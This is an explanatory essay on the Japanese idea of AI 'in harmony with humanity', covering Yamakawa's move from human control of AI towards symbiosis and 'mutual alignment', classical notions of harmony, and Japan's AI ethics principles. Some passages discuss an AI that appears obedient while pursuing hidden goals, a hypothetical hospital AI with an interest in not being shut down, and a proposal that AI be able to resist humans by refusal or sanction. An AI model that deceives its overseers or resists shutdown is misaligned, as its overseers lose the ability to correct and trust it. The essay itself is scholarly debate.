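# AI "in harmony with humanity": a Japanese guiding principle and its place in AI alignment

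## Where the phrase comes from

"A world in which AI exists in harmony with humanity" is the vision of the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese non-profit organisation that promotes research on brain-inspired artificial intelligence. The phrase raises the question of how people and machines should relate to one another once machines can do most of what people can. Much of the English-language work on that question is about how to make AI serve human wishes or stay under human authority. The Initiative's chair, the AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa, has gradually developed the phrase into a different answer, a programme of "symbiosis" between humans and AI (in Japanese *kyōsei*, living together in mutual dependence).

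Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle the range of problems a person can, including ones its designers did not foresee. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Value alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior consistent with human values, intentions or interests. Control means keeping an AI system under human authority through oversight, restriction and correction, whatever goals the system has. An off switch, for example, is a means of control, and a working one stops a badly aligned system as well as a well-aligned one. The best-known alignment technique for today's chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers show people alternative answers and ask which is better, train a second model to predict those preferences, and then adjust the chatbot so that the second model scores its answers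 higher.

### The Initiative and its plan

The Initiative grew out of a seminar. Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo and Yuuji Ichisugi of Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology started work under the name "whole brain architecture", and the group held its first open seminar on 19 December 2013. Yamakawa told the story in *Full Transcript* (2017), the long version of an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. By then the group had more than 4,300 participants on Facebook. The chairman of Dwango, the internet company behind the video site Nico Nico Douga, came to the seminar in 2014, and that October Dwango opened an AI laboratory with Yamakawa as its director.

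The non-profit followed in August 2015. Arakawa and Yamakawa write in *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative* that its purpose was to support research towards AI with human-like cognitive abilities by studying the architecture of the whole brain. The Initiative held seminars and hackathons, compiled teaching materials and developed software for researchers to build on. Its officers had their main jobs at Dwango, the University of Tokyo and national research institutes such as RIKEN. When the newspaper *Nikkei* presented it as a joint venture of industry and academia, the Initiative published a correction, which is reproduced on the aggregator Hatena Bookmark. The Initiative said that an independent board and a steering committee set its policy, that it kept separate accounts, and that it meant to publish in full whatever AI technology it developed.

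Yamakawa came to AI from physics and an early interest in psychology. He turned to neural networks in 1989, and took up reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward, because he wanted to know how people form their own sense of values. He wrote his 1992 doctoral thesis on it at the University of Tokyo, then worked at Fujitsu's laboratories. At the time of the interview he was also chief editor of the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence.

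The Initiative aims to build a human-like AGI "by learning from the architecture of the entire brain". This means connecting existing kinds of machine-learning modules in a pattern based on the brain's wiring. Yamakawa called the brain a coarse reference and did not propose to copy it neuron by neuron or to wait until neuroscience had explained it. The official target was AGI by around 2030, the average of estimates from people involved in the Initiative.

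Two of his reasons for working this way concern harmony. He expected an AI that thinks like a human to be easier to talk to and easier to give human-like values, even after it surpassed human intelligence. He considered this equivalent to what the Future of Life Institute called value alignment. He also thought a common blueprint would let many researchers contribute to one platform, which would make it hard for any single owner to claim the result. In 2017, no experiment supported either expectation, but they explain why an engineering group had a vision statement about humanity. The group expected harmony to come from building a human-like AI and building it openly.

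### The vision statement and its wording

The Initiative sets out its "basic ideas" as a vision, a mission and values. The vision is to create a world "in which AI exists in harmony with humanity". The mission is to promote the open development of whole brain architecture, so that "human-friendly" AGI becomes a public good for all mankind. The values are to study (deepen and spread expertise), imagine (broaden one's views through public dialogue) and build (create AGI through open collaboration). Harmony appears only in the vision, and neither the mission nor the values define it. They imply that the Initiative's members would pursue harmony by publishing, talking with the public and sharing their work, but they don't describe the relation between people and AI that would result.

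In Japanese, the vision reads 「人類と調和した人工知能のある世界」 (*jinrui to chōwa shita jinkō chinō no aru sekai*), literally "a world that has artificial intelligence in harmony with humanity". Yamakawa (2017), in *全脳アーキテクチャ・アプローチ* ("The Whole Brain Architecture Approach"), used it as the subtitle of a lecture in a Kobe University series on 17 January 2017. *Chōwa* is the ordinary Japanese word for harmony, whether of colours, sounds or people. An early tentative English translation had "in concord with humanity", but the current English statement uses "harmony". "Concord" suggests agreement between parties, while "harmony" suggests different parts that fit together.

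In the official English sentence, it is AI that exists in harmony with humanity. The Japanese phrase is slightly looser, since "in harmony with humanity" could in principle modify "world", but the natural reading is that it modifies the nearest noun, "artificial intelligence". Near the end of his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Yamakawa likewise described the Initiative's aim in his own words as an AI "that can harmonize with humans". Shortening the vision to "a world in harmony with humanity" therefore changes its subject from AI to the world. Under the official wording, one would examine the AI and how it relates to people, whereas the shorthand would mean examining the whole state of affairs, including who owns the machines and who lives well beside them. The shorthand also makes it unclear what humanity is supposed to be in harmony with, since humanity is part of the world.

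In both versions, the AI (or the world) harmonises with humanity, with no suggestion that people should change. In later proposals, Yamakawa does ask people to change.

The Initiative was founded in August 2015 and the phrase was in use by January 2017, but the founding date alone does not show how old the phrase is. It is very unlikely to have come from the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 short guidelines on AI research, ethics and longer-term issues, which the Future of Life Institute published on 3 February 2017, seventeen days after Yamakawa's lecture. The principles may still have shaped how the Initiative understood its vision. It helped translate them into Japanese and wrote, in a post that Hatena Bookmark reproduces, that they had greatly influenced its own philosophy.

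### An ecosystem of shared intelligent agents

Yamakawa had described the world he had in mind more fully in July 2015, a month before the Initiative began. His description of a desirable future was only a few sentences long, and he repeated it in the 2017 interview. He called that future an "ecosystem of shared intelligent agents", or EcSIA.

The ecosystem has two kinds of inhabitants, augmented human beings and "various public AIs". Yamakawa did not define "public", but given the Initiative's mission, he most likely meant AI that everyone shares and no company owns. He did not mention people who decline augmentation, or privately owned AI. In the ecosystem, "the happiness of all humans will be balanced against the survival of humankind", which implies that these two goods can conflict.

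His account of risk in the same interview helps explain why they might diverge. He asked his readers to picture a large field in which everyone carries a bamboo spear, and then a very small room in which everyone has a bomb. People killing each other in the field are very unlikely to cause human extinction, but anyone who sets off a bomb in the room may kill everybody. He said that ten people might watch and trust one another under such conditions, but ten billion could not. For Yamakawa, the danger grows with the number of decision-makers able to destroy humanity, and it would grow further if AI systems became decision-makers. A society could lower that number by taking powers away from its members, but this would reduce their freedom and perhaps their happiness. He did not explicitly connect this risk to his ecosystem, but the connection would explain why he wanted a balance and why he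 thought somebody or something had to maintain it.

The two published versions of the interview differ on who keeps the balance. In the full transcript, the balancing happens "under the purview of a superintelligence". In the edited version, published eleven days later as the Future of Life Institute's *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), it happens "under the support of superintelligence". The new wording changes the superintelligence from a kind of overseer to an assistant. The editors said they had cut heavily for brevity, but this change saves no space. A later sentence, identical in both versions, gives people a role too: the ecosystem is too complex and vast for any human to understand completely, but humans "can control its basic directions".

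So in the sketch, humans steer at the top level and machines manage, to some degree, what lies beneath it. Yamakawa left out the hard part, which is how people would choose sensible directions for a system that none of them fully understands. The idea is not absurd, since voters and governments steer economies that nobody fully understands, but those economies are made up of people, whom other people can question and dismiss.

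The last element is the sharing of wealth. Humans must use their control to ensure that the "grace and wealth" of the ecosystem reach everyone. The sketch includes no mechanism for this, but elsewhere in the interview Yamakawa suggested something like a basic income to remedy the gap he expected between people who profit from AI and people who do not. In Japan, it might come to 70,000 or 80,000 yen (about $700 to $800) per person per month. He feared that without such a measure, economic discontent would make war more likely.

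### The lecture in Sofia

Yamakawa brought the ecosystem and the vision statement together in a lecture at the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences, "The Future of AI ~ in harmony with humanity ~". The Academy's summary dates it to 27 February but omits the year, which was 2019. The programme of a conference for policymakers, *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), lists him as speaking at a Sofia hotel on 26 February 2019, and the Bulgarian weekly Аз-буки (2019) covered the lecture in its issue of 21–27 March.

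In *The Future of AI*, Yamakawa (2019) argued that AI had entered daily life and revived whole industries, and that by then it would be "rather impossible" to stop its development. The United States and China were leading a global competition, which raised the fear that the wealth from AI would be spread unevenly. He thought AGI would become likely after 2030, and that an advanced AGI might improve itself until its abilities rose on their own (an "intelligence explosion") or set new goals for its own development. He therefore argued that everyone with a stake in AI, including developers, should unite early behind a common goal, and he proposed "a sustainable ecosystem where AI exists in harmony with humanity". He tied this goal to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals and their promise to leave no one behind.

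In this argument, harmony describes a relation between people and machines, and it is also a goal for rival developers to agree on. Countries and companies racing to develop AI have little reason to trust one another, and Yamakawa offered them an aim broad enough for all to endorse. The aim is so broad, however, that developers who endorse it can still build quite different things.

In the same passage, Yamakawa said people should unite so that they can "take control over such a highly advanced intelligence" and prepare to share their lives with it. He did not treat control and coexistence as conflicting goals. He may have meant control only over basic directions, as in the 2015 sketch. But he had also suggested a blunter form of control in March 2017, at a forum that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications held at the University of Tokyo. There he proposed a network kill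 switch as one way to limit the autonomy of AI running in the cloud. Although he sought harmony with AI, he told a reporter from Аз-буки that people should fear it because it is an enormous power.

### From harmony to symbiosis

After 2019 the vision statement's vocabulary spread to new organisations, and its meaning changed. The Initiative began to discuss what would follow AGI as well as how to build it. In December 2019 Yamakawa argued on social media that the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence, marks the limit of evolution's basic strategy, in which many independent, varied organisms compete locally. The discussion that followed included the evolutionary linguist Kazuo Okanoya and the science-fiction writer Satoshi Hase, among others, and led to a seminar in March 2020 on the end of biological evolution and the world after the singularity,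 according to the Initiative's announcement on Hatena Bookmark.

The AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese non-profit, came next and was active by June 2024. Its chair, Koichi Takahashi of Keio University and RIKEN, also helped to lead the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative. In *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan*, Takahashi (2024) described ALIGN as a network of researchers and practitioners meant to prepare a future "where AI is harmoniously implemented in society". Its other directors were Ryota Kanai, the co-founder, who heads the neurotechnology company Araya; Ippei Fujisawa, also of Araya; Yusuke Hayashi of Digital Design; and Yamakawa. Dan Hendrycks of the American Center for AI Safety was an external adviser. ALIGN had about 100 active members in its online workspace, many of them volunteers. Takahashi built it because Japan had paid relatively little attention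 to long-term risks from AI and had few alignment researchers, despite its large research population and prominent place in international AI governance.

ALIGN set itself a wider task than alignment in the usual sense. Takahashi quoted a British government report that defines alignment as bringing an AI system's goals and behaviour into line with its developer's values and intentions, and a broader definition by the researcher Tan Zhi Xuan, in which autonomous systems act robustly "in our collective interests". He then divided the field by whether the AI is present or future, and by whether the problem concerns a single system or a larger scale. For a single present-day system, the task is to match it to the intentions of developers and users and to prevent harm and misuse; his map of techniques includes RLHF. For a single future system with more autonomy, the task is to control it and align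 its behaviour with human values. On the larger scale, the task for both present and future AI is "a harmonious society", made up first of humans and AI and later of humans, AI and AGI. Harmony here describes the society, as it does in the loose shorthand for the Initiative's vision.

By then Yamakawa was less confident about control. In *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* ("Human-brain-like AI as a bridge between superintelligence and humanity"), a symposium paper for the Niigata University of International and Information Studies, Yamakawa (2024) wrote that humanity may find it difficult to keep superintelligence under control. He proposed "mutual alignment", in which humans and superintelligence adjust to each other and each recognises the other's sovereignty and dignity. Five years earlier, in Sofia, he had asked his audience to prepare for both control and coexistence, but now coexistence had to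 be possible even if control failed. Brain-like AI, once the Initiative's main goal, became a go-between that could help the two sides trust each other.

On 13 June 2025 Yamakawa published the Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto under his own name. It states his belief that humanity's most promising route to a sustainable future is for "diverse intelligences", including humans and AIs, to live in symbiosis and flourish together while protecting each other's well-being and averting catastrophic risks. The statement drops the word "harmony" and treats humans as one kind of intelligence among several, with duties towards the others, rather than as the reference point. Yamakawa had hinted at this step in 2017, when he told the Future of Life Institute his "very personal view" that surviving intelligence, human or otherwise, is what deserves to be preserved.

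A signature campaign followed. The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* (2025) describes a meeting held in Tokyo and online on 15 July 2025 for people who were interested in the manifesto but had concerns that kept them from signing. The chapter's *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* covers a meeting a week later, which turned to concrete measures, including an "AI immune system".

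ALIGN gave these activities a permanent home on 1 January 2026, when it set up the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter within its own organisation. In the founding announcement, *Greetings on the Establishment of "Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter"*, Yamakawa (2026) writes that the Chapter was founded because the situation in which humanity can unilaterally use and control AI "as a mere tool" is changing. Yamakawa chairs a council with thirteen other members. They include AI researchers from Kyoto University and Kyoto Tachibana University, a computational neuroscientist at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, a legal philosopher at Keio, a phenomenologist at Hokkaido University, a sociologist of risk, several entrepreneurs and consultants, and a writer who comments on AI risk on X under a pseudonym. The council has close ties to the older organisations. One councillor is a director of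 ALIGN, another works at Araya, and Yamakawa still lists the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative as one of his two affiliations. The Chapter had not yet written its mission when it was founded, but Yamakawa promised one "in due course". On 1 March 2026 the Chapter published a logo and relaunched its website.

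## What "harmony" can mean between humans and AI

### Four Japanese words

English writers use "harmony" or "coexistence" for at least four Japanese words. *Wa* (和) means peace and good relations within a group, and the same character is used for the Chinese word *he*, the term for harmony in the Confucian classics. *Chōwa* (調和), the word in the Initiative's vision statement, adds a character meaning "to tune" or "to adjust", which suggests that someone has brought the parts into proportion. *Kyōson* (共存) means existing together, and *kyōsei* (共生) means living together.

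The words *kyōson* (existing side by side) and *kyōsei* (living together) are easily confused, and the difference matters for AI. The biologists Hayakawa and Hayakawa (2023), in *4つの共生論* ("Four theories of *kyōsei*"), argue that parties who live together must respond to each other. If they merely occupy the same place, *kyōson* is the better word. One of their examples is the brown bear of Hokkaido. People there clear undergrowth to keep bears out of the towns and call this *kyōsei* with bears, although the work succeeds when people and bears never meet. Satake (2022), in *共生の倫理（その2）* ("The ethics of symbiosis, part 2"), stresses dependence. For Satake, the ethics of *kyōsei* belongs to human beings who try to be independent and discover that they cannot be. By that standard, people and machines that did not need each other would not be in *kyōsei*, however long they existed side by side.

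The word *kyōsei* has two separate origins. In 1888 the Japanese lichen researcher Manabu Miyoshi used it to translate *Symbiose*, a term the German botanist Anton de Bary had adopted nine years earlier to describe lichens. In a lichen, a fungus houses algae and feeds on what they make from sunlight. In 1922 Benkyō Shiio, a priest of the Pure Land school of Buddhism, used the same two characters to name a movement that taught that nothing exists independently of everything else. Shiio held that people were in *kyōsei* whether they knew it or not, whereas biologists use the word for a relation that two species may or may not have and that can harm one of them.

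From about the 1980s, *kyōsei* also became a social ideal in campaigns about the environment and the place of disabled people and foreigners in society. Fuse writes in *What is Kyosei?* that political parties of both right and left have adopted it. When Osaka University set up a department for the subject, its staff considered "coexistence", "symbiosis" and "conviviality" for the English name but kept "kyosei".

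Writing about AI has the same ambiguity. In their introduction to a symposium in the 2023 academic year, organisers at Chuo University discuss *kyōsei* between humanity and AI "as a tool", much as one might speak of living with cars. Hayakawa and Hayakawa similarly treat *kyōsei* with AI software as a way of dealing with things, like living with risk or with water. They allow that robots able to converse may come to belong among the beings that people feel to be alive. In Yamakawa's programme, the AI is a party to the relationship and has duties of its own. His English wording varies, however. In the founding announcement of the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, he calls his Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto a "Manifesto for Coexistence with Intelligence".

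### Harmony as useful difference

The classical source that bears most directly on AI is a conversation in the *Zuo Commentary*, an ancient Chinese chronicle. The duke of Qi remarks that only a courtier named Ju is in harmony with him, and his minister Yan Ying answers that Ju is merely the same as the duke, not in harmony with him. In the translation in Frog in Well's *Mixing water with water* (2013), Yan Ying compares harmony to a stew. The cook combines fish and meat with water, salt and plum vinegar, adds whatever is lacking and reduces whatever is too strong. A good minister similarly improves a plan the duke favours by pointing out what is wrong with it, and points out what is good in a plan the duke rejects. Yan Ying compares Ju's habit of approving whatever the duke approves to seasoning water with more water.

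Another translation, in Frog in Well's *Like mixing water with water* (2009), has Ju "conform". The historian who posted it used the passage to teach students the difference between a minister and a toady. The same contrast appears in the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, where the morally refined person "harmonizes but does not seek sameness" and the petty person does the reverse.

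The philosopher Chenyang Li has built a general account of harmony on these texts. *The Philosophy of Harmony in Classical Confucianism* (2008) argues that the parties to Confucian harmony stay different and that the tension between them sustains their relation, so harmony is "not 'perfect agreement'". Each party has to accept limits for the sake of the others and in return gets room to flourish. Li concludes that monopoly and hegemony are contrary to harmony. He also separates harmony from going along with bad conduct, citing the Confucian thinker Xunzi, who called it fawning to harmonise with others by wickedness. His book *The Confucian Philosophy of Harmony* (2014) defends the same view.

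The classical Confucians may not have fully held this view. The sinologist Christian Soffel doubts that harmony was a leading idea for them. He thinks it was at most a background influence on ideas that modern readers can interpret as valuing harmony. Li grants that the *Analects* and the *Mencius* contain little about the concept. His account is therefore safer to read as a philosophical theory that draws on old texts than as a report of what everyone in the tradition believed.

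The stew is also a weak model for living together because the fish gains nothing from being in it. The person who eats it benefits, and the cook decides how much of each ingredient to use and which flavours to reduce. Yan Ying's comparison explains why differences can be useful, but it does not show that a relation is good for those who differ, or settle who should be the cook. Yamakawa's 2015 sketch had the same gap, since humans are among the ingredients if its superintelligence is the cook.

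### Harmony as deference

Japan's most famous statement about *wa* opens the Seventeen-Article Constitution, a set of moral instructions for officials. The court chronicle dates it to 604 and attributes it to Prince Shōtoku, regent to Empress Suiko. According to Schlager Group's *Japanese Seventeen-Article Constitution*, there is some evidence that others wrote it and credited him after his death.

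Hakken Japan's *The Seventeen Article Constitution of Prince Shōtoku* (2016) reproduces W. G. Aston's translation, in which article 1 begins, "Harmony is to be valued, and an avoidance of wanton opposition to be honoured." The word "wanton" leaves room for justified opposition. A handout from the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga gives the phrase as "quarrels should be avoided", which leaves less room. The original phrase, 無忤, means roughly "not going against" and has no word for "wanton". The article lists people who disobey their lords and fathers among the failures of harmony, but does not mention lords who refuse to listen.

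Yet article 1 also expresses hope for "concord in the discussion of business", through which right views will gain acceptance. Under article 17, which World History Encyclopedia's *Prince Shotoku* quotes, nobody should decide important matters alone, because such decisions may go wrong and consulting many people makes the right conclusion more likely. Yan Ying wanted ministers to speak up for much the same reason. The two articles are consistent if officials are to argue before a decision and obey after it, but a superior who dislikes argument can quote only article 1.

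The Chinese texts have a similar tension. In the family roles that Li quotes from the *Book of Rites*, the father is to be caring and the son filial, the husband "appropriate" and the wife "deferential". Everyone has obligations, but the obligation to give way falls mostly on one side. Li considers this a bias that Confucianism inherited from a patriarchal society, and he wants harmony between husband and wife to mean an equal partnership. That is a reasonable correction, but it relies on a belief in equality that is not part of the idea of harmony, since someone who thought the old roles were fair could call the old marriage harmonious too.

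The tradition thus supports two readings: harmony can come from differences that improve one another, or from subordinates giving way to keep the peace. In *Soup, harmony, and disagreement*, the philosopher David Wong argues that harmony can be compatible with the freedom to think differently and can even support it, but that conflict between the two is always possible. The two kinds of harmony may look identical from outside, since a court can be quiet either because its ministers have argued their way to a good plan or because they are afraid to argue.

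### Hamada's three senses of *kyōsei*

*Kyōsei* also has several senses that need to be distinguished. In April 2026, Hiroaki Hamada, who describes himself as a research team leader at Araya, separated an ecological, a multicultural and a technological sense in his slides for a research camp, *共生概念の整理と AIアライメントの構想* ("Sorting out concepts of *kyōsei* and a design for AI alignment"). He argued that people who mix these senses up talk past one another, and he asked which relation AI designers should have in mind, or whether they need all three.

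**Ecological *kyōsei*** is a relation between species. Each keeps its own metabolism, and they exchange food, shelter or services. Biologists classify these relations by who gains and who loses:

- in mutualism, both species gain;
- in commensalism, one gains and the other is unaffected;
- in amensalism, one is harmed and the other is unaffected;
- in parasitism, one gains at the other's expense.

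Hamada stresses that a pair of organisms can move along the range from mutualism to parasitism. Some fungi live on plant roots and supply the plant with phosphorus in return for sugar. In soil that is already rich in phosphorus, the plant benefits less and the fungus becomes more like a parasite, even if the fungus itself has not changed. Hayakawa and Hayakawa give a harsher example, a single-celled organism called the green paramecium, which keeps algae inside its body and trades nutrients with them. It digests the algae in the dark, when they can no longer photosynthesise.

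Both examples matter for AI because they show a partnership going bad when one partner no longer has anything the other needs. AI systems now depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, but a superintelligence might learn to provide these for itself. Even a reader who defended *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* on the forum LessWrong granted that humanity could offer only limited value to an all-powerful superintelligence, and said Yamakawa acknowledges this too.

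Mutualism lasts when partners can detect and punish cheating. Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish but sometimes cheat by biting off healthy mucus, and the larger fish then chase them or go elsewhere. Legumes house bacteria that turn nitrogen from the air into fertiliser, and the plant cuts the oxygen supply to bacteria that stop doing so. Hamada compares a cheating cleaner fish to an AI that appears obedient while pursuing its own goals. He infers that symbiosis with AI would need something like an immune system, which should restrain even well-meaning AI whose growth erodes human autonomy. But a legume can punish its bacteria because it controls their oxygen, and people could punish a superintelligence only if they could notice its cheating and still controlled something it needed.

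**Multicultural *kyōsei*** is a relation between groups of people. Each group keeps its own culture, and what they exchange is mainly recognition and a share in public life. Scholars at Osaka University define it as living together in equal relationships while recognising one another's cultures and identities. Two of them, in work that Hayakawa and Hayakawa discuss, describe the process with a formula:

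A + B → A′ + B′ + α

A is the majority and B is the minority. When they meet, both change (to A′ and B′) and produce some new value, α. If only B changed, that would be assimilation.

For Hamada, this kind of *kyōsei* ranges from integration to exclusion, and legal rights and dialogue keep it stable. Exclusion is the obvious way for it to fail, but Katsura (2020), in *創発的パラダイムとしての「共生学」の確立に向けて* ("Towards establishing *kyōsei* studies as an emergent paradigm"), reviews criticism that the majority's own talk and practice of *kyōsei* can also harm the people it is supposed to include. Japanese philosophers also disagree about what a good outcome would be. Fuse reports a classification by the philosopher Shuji Ozeki. One version, which Ozeki associates with the architect Kisho Kurokawa, protects traditional communities in "sanctuaries". Another, associated with the legal philosopher Tatsuo Inoue,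 relies on open competition to keep people different. A third, associated with Kohei Hanazaki, an advocate of rights for the indigenous Ainu people, puts the needs of the weaker party first. Applied to AI, the first version might mean that humans live in a protected reserve while AI runs everything else, and the second would mean that humans compete with AI and probably lose.

Rights and dialogue work among people partly because no human group is vastly more intelligent than the rest, and because all groups can, in principle, appeal to the same courts. A superintelligence might be able to ignore any court. Multicultural *kyōsei* therefore describes fair treatment well but offers less help with enforcing it.

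**Conviviality** is a relation between people and their technology. The term comes from the social critic Ivan Illich's *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), whose Japanese translation renders it as *jiritsu kyōsei*, "self-reliant living together". Japanese philosophers had compared it with symbiosis before anyone applied it to AI alignment. In their review of Takashi Kawamoto's *共生から* ("From *kyōsei*", 2008), Kojima and Miyagi describe how Kawamoto contrasted conviviality with symbiosis to draw attention to living with people unlike oneself.

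In the technological sense, a tool extends what people can do, while they spend time on it and come to depend on it. Illich, who counted institutions such as schools and hospitals as tools, thought that tools pass two watersheds. A tool benefits people after the first, but after the second it is so dominant that they can no longer manage without it. Cars, for instance, let people travel further, until towns spread out so much that walking is no longer practical. Hamada describes the relation between people and tools as ranging from freedom to servitude. He thinks it stays healthy through "agonistic negotiation", a continuing contest in which neither side expects to settle every disagreement.

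By the standard of conviviality, an AI system can be dangerous even if it never cheats. It could do exactly what its users want and still leave them unable to write, plan or decide for themselves. Hamada concludes that even a perfectly aligned AI could erode human autonomy.

### A working definition

A usable definition has to exclude both mere coexistence and enforced quiet, and it has to work even if one party is far stronger than the other. Harmony between humans and AI, in this working sense, is a relation that meets four conditions:

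- **Difference:** humans and AI each keep abilities and aims of their own.
- **Adjustment:** each changes what it does in response to the other.
- **No loss:** neither is worse off than if the relation had never formed.
- **Objection:** each can resist what the other does, by argument, refusal or sanction, with a real chance of changing it.

The ideas of difference and objection come from Yan Ying. Adjustment distinguishes *kyōsei* from *kyōson*, and the condition that nobody loses rules out parasitism. The Chinese philosopher Xia Yonghong proposes two stricter principles, mutual benefit and mutual recognition, for what he calls "value symbiosis" with AI. Requiring only that nobody loses is more cautious, because nobody knows whether AI systems can benefit from anything. If they cannot, the condition protects only humans.

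A gain need not be practical. Yagi (2020), in *共生概念の二類型* ("Two types in the concept of *kyōsei*"), distinguishes two kinds of relation. In the first, each party wants some resource the other has. People value the second kind for its own sake, as they do friendship. Either kind can count toward whether a party is better or worse off.

The no-loss condition compares how well a party fares inside the relation (*I*) with how it would fare if the relation had never begun (*N*). Comparing *I* with how the party would fare if it left today (*L*) can overstate the benefit, because dependence lowers *L*. Someone who has forgotten how to find their way without a navigation app is much better off with the app than without it, partly because the app has made them worse at navigating. *N* is often hard to estimate, and it may have no meaning for a party that owes its existence to the relation, as an AI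 system does. If it has none, one can only ask whether the party's existence is a good one for a being of its kind.

### Five cases

**Livestock.** Biologists regard domestication as a product of symbiosis, and by a biologist's measure cattle have done well, because farming has made them extremely numerous. Japan's animal welfare law, which covers farm animals, lists *kyōsei* between people and animals among its aims. But a cow can do little about when it breeds or dies, so the relation fails the objection condition. Whether it also fails the loss condition depends on how the farmer treats the animal, and it is hard to call a short life in a crowded shed good. Hamada describes domestication as a partnership that starts out mutual and turns into exploitation. He applies this to today's AI training, including RLHF, in which people define the values and the AI has to conform. The roles could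 also be reversed, with a superintelligence keeping humans healthy, numerous and content while making every important decision for them. This might pass as ecological mutualism, and it would satisfy anyone who takes harmony to mean deference. Without the objection condition, the working definition might have to accept it too.

**Mitochondria** supply energy inside the cells of animals and plants, and they descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Neither partner can now do without the other. In the ecological sense this is among the most successful partnerships known, and it involves constant adjustment. But it largely fails to preserve difference, because a mitochondrion is now closer to a part of the cell than to a partner. Hayakawa and Hayakawa call this side of symbiosis "evolution by loss". Chloroplasts, which descend from another group of bacteria, have lost many of their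 genes, while the ancestors of plants lost the ability to catch prey. Hamada speculates about a similar union of a person, AI inside the body (such as a brain–machine interface) and an AI assistant, and asks whether people should accept a merger they could never undo. Someone might reasonably choose such a merger, but the result would be a new kind of individual rather than a human and an AI living in harmony.

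In an **armed truce**, two hostile states stop fighting because each could destroy the other. They remain different, adjust to each other's weapons, and can make each other reconsider through threats. But neither would be worse off if the other did not exist, since it could then stop paying for an army and living in fear. This is *kyōson*, existing side by side, and it lacks the mutual support in Li's account of harmony. If the two states began to trade, they would move towards *kyōsei* even before they disarmed. A truce between humans and AI would also be fragile, because it would last only while each could seriously hurt the other, and AI abilities are growing much faster than human ones.

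In a committee where nobody dares dissent, every vote is unanimous. If harmony means deference, this committee is harmonious, and article 1, read unkindly, would support it. But the committee breaks article 17, because formal discussion will not catch mistakes if nobody can disagree. Its members may privately hold quite different views, but those views never affect the decision. In Yan Ying's terms, the chair is surrounded by Jus. The harm falls partly on the chair, who makes worse decisions while believing that everyone agrees.

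**A perfectly obedient machine.** An AI might do whatever its user asks and never object. If it has no aims of its own, only the user has anything at stake, and conviviality is the only sense of *kyōsei* that clearly applies. The machine may then expand the user's freedom or, past Illich's second watershed, undermine it. If the machine does have aims and its makers have trained it never to act on them, the relation fails the test of whether the machine can object, as the relation with livestock does. A smoothly running household or company that used the machine would look the same in both cases.

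Suppose the machine still obeys but tells its user plainly when a plan is likely to fail, and the user listens. It then behaves like Yan Ying's good minister, who corrected the duke's plans and left the decision to him. If the machine also has an outlook of its own and nobody loses by the arrangement, the relation meets all four conditions. Harmony on this definition is therefore compatible with human control of AI, provided the AI can speak and has some chance of being heard. Yamakawa's mutual alignment requires more, because each side can recognise the other's sovereignty only if there are some decisions that the human cannot overrule.

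## Harmony and human-centredness in Japan's AI principles

The Japanese government usually calls the society it wants AI to serve "human-centric" or "human-centred". Its expert panels have also written about living in harmony with AI, so Yamakawa's circle is not alone in using that language. In the government's texts, however, AI is a technology that people live with, and only people have dignity or interests. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), a professional body, came closer to treating AI as a party to the relationship in 2017, when it set a condition that AI must meet before it can become a member of society.

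### What each phrase decides

"Human-centric" means that people's interests come before an AI system's when the two conflict. "In harmony" describes parties that fit together, but doesn't specify whose interests come first in a conflict.

Suppose a hospital wants to shut down an AI system that has developed its own interest in continuing to run. On a human-centric view, the hospital need only ask how the shutdown would affect patients and staff. The system's interest could count, at most, when the options were equally good for people. Someone aiming at harmony would also have to ask whether the shutdown would harm the system and whether the system had any chance to object, and would still need a further rule to decide what to do.

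Harmony and human-centredness conflict only if AI has interests. A hospital cannot wrong its spreadsheets, so living in harmony with them would just mean using them well. An official who thinks of AI in this way can call for both without contradiction. The drafters of Japan's principles do not credit machines with interests, so they have not had to argue that human interests outrank them.

### The ninth article

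*The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines* (2017) has nine articles. The first eight set out professional ethics for the Society's members, including serving humanity's welfare, obeying the law, respecting privacy and being honest about what their systems cannot do. The ninth concerns AI itself, which, in the English version, must follow the same policies as the members "in order to become a member or a quasi-member of society".

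The Japanese original sets out a condition for entry more clearly than the English, which sounds like an order addressed to machines. In the Japanese, AI "must be able to comply" (遵守できなければならない) with the guidelines in the same way as the Society's members if it is to become a member of society or something close to one. This condition is necessary, but the article doesn't specify what else a society might require, so an AI that meets it is not guaranteed admission. Neither version describes AI as already a member.

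To meet even that condition, an AI would need to be a fairly full moral agent. A thermostat never violates anyone's privacy, but nobody would say that it complies with a privacy rule. Applying the other articles to an AI makes the demand more concrete:

- Article 1 would have it contribute to the peace, safety and welfare of humanity.
- Article 5 makes members responsible for keeping AI under control, so an AI bound by it would have to help people control AI, presumably including itself.
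- Article 7 would have it check the effects of the AI technologies it had developed and warn society of any danger it found. It would need to judge what counts as a danger and be free to speak about it.
- Article 8 asks members to keep improving themselves. That is harmless advice for a researcher, but an AI that followed it without limit might set off the intelligence explosion that Yamakawa described in Sofia.

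Articles 5 and 8 could therefore conflict for an AI, though they rarely do for a human member. The list is also human-centred. The AI would join society by taking on a researcher's duties to humanity, and no article mentions a duty that anyone owes to the AI.

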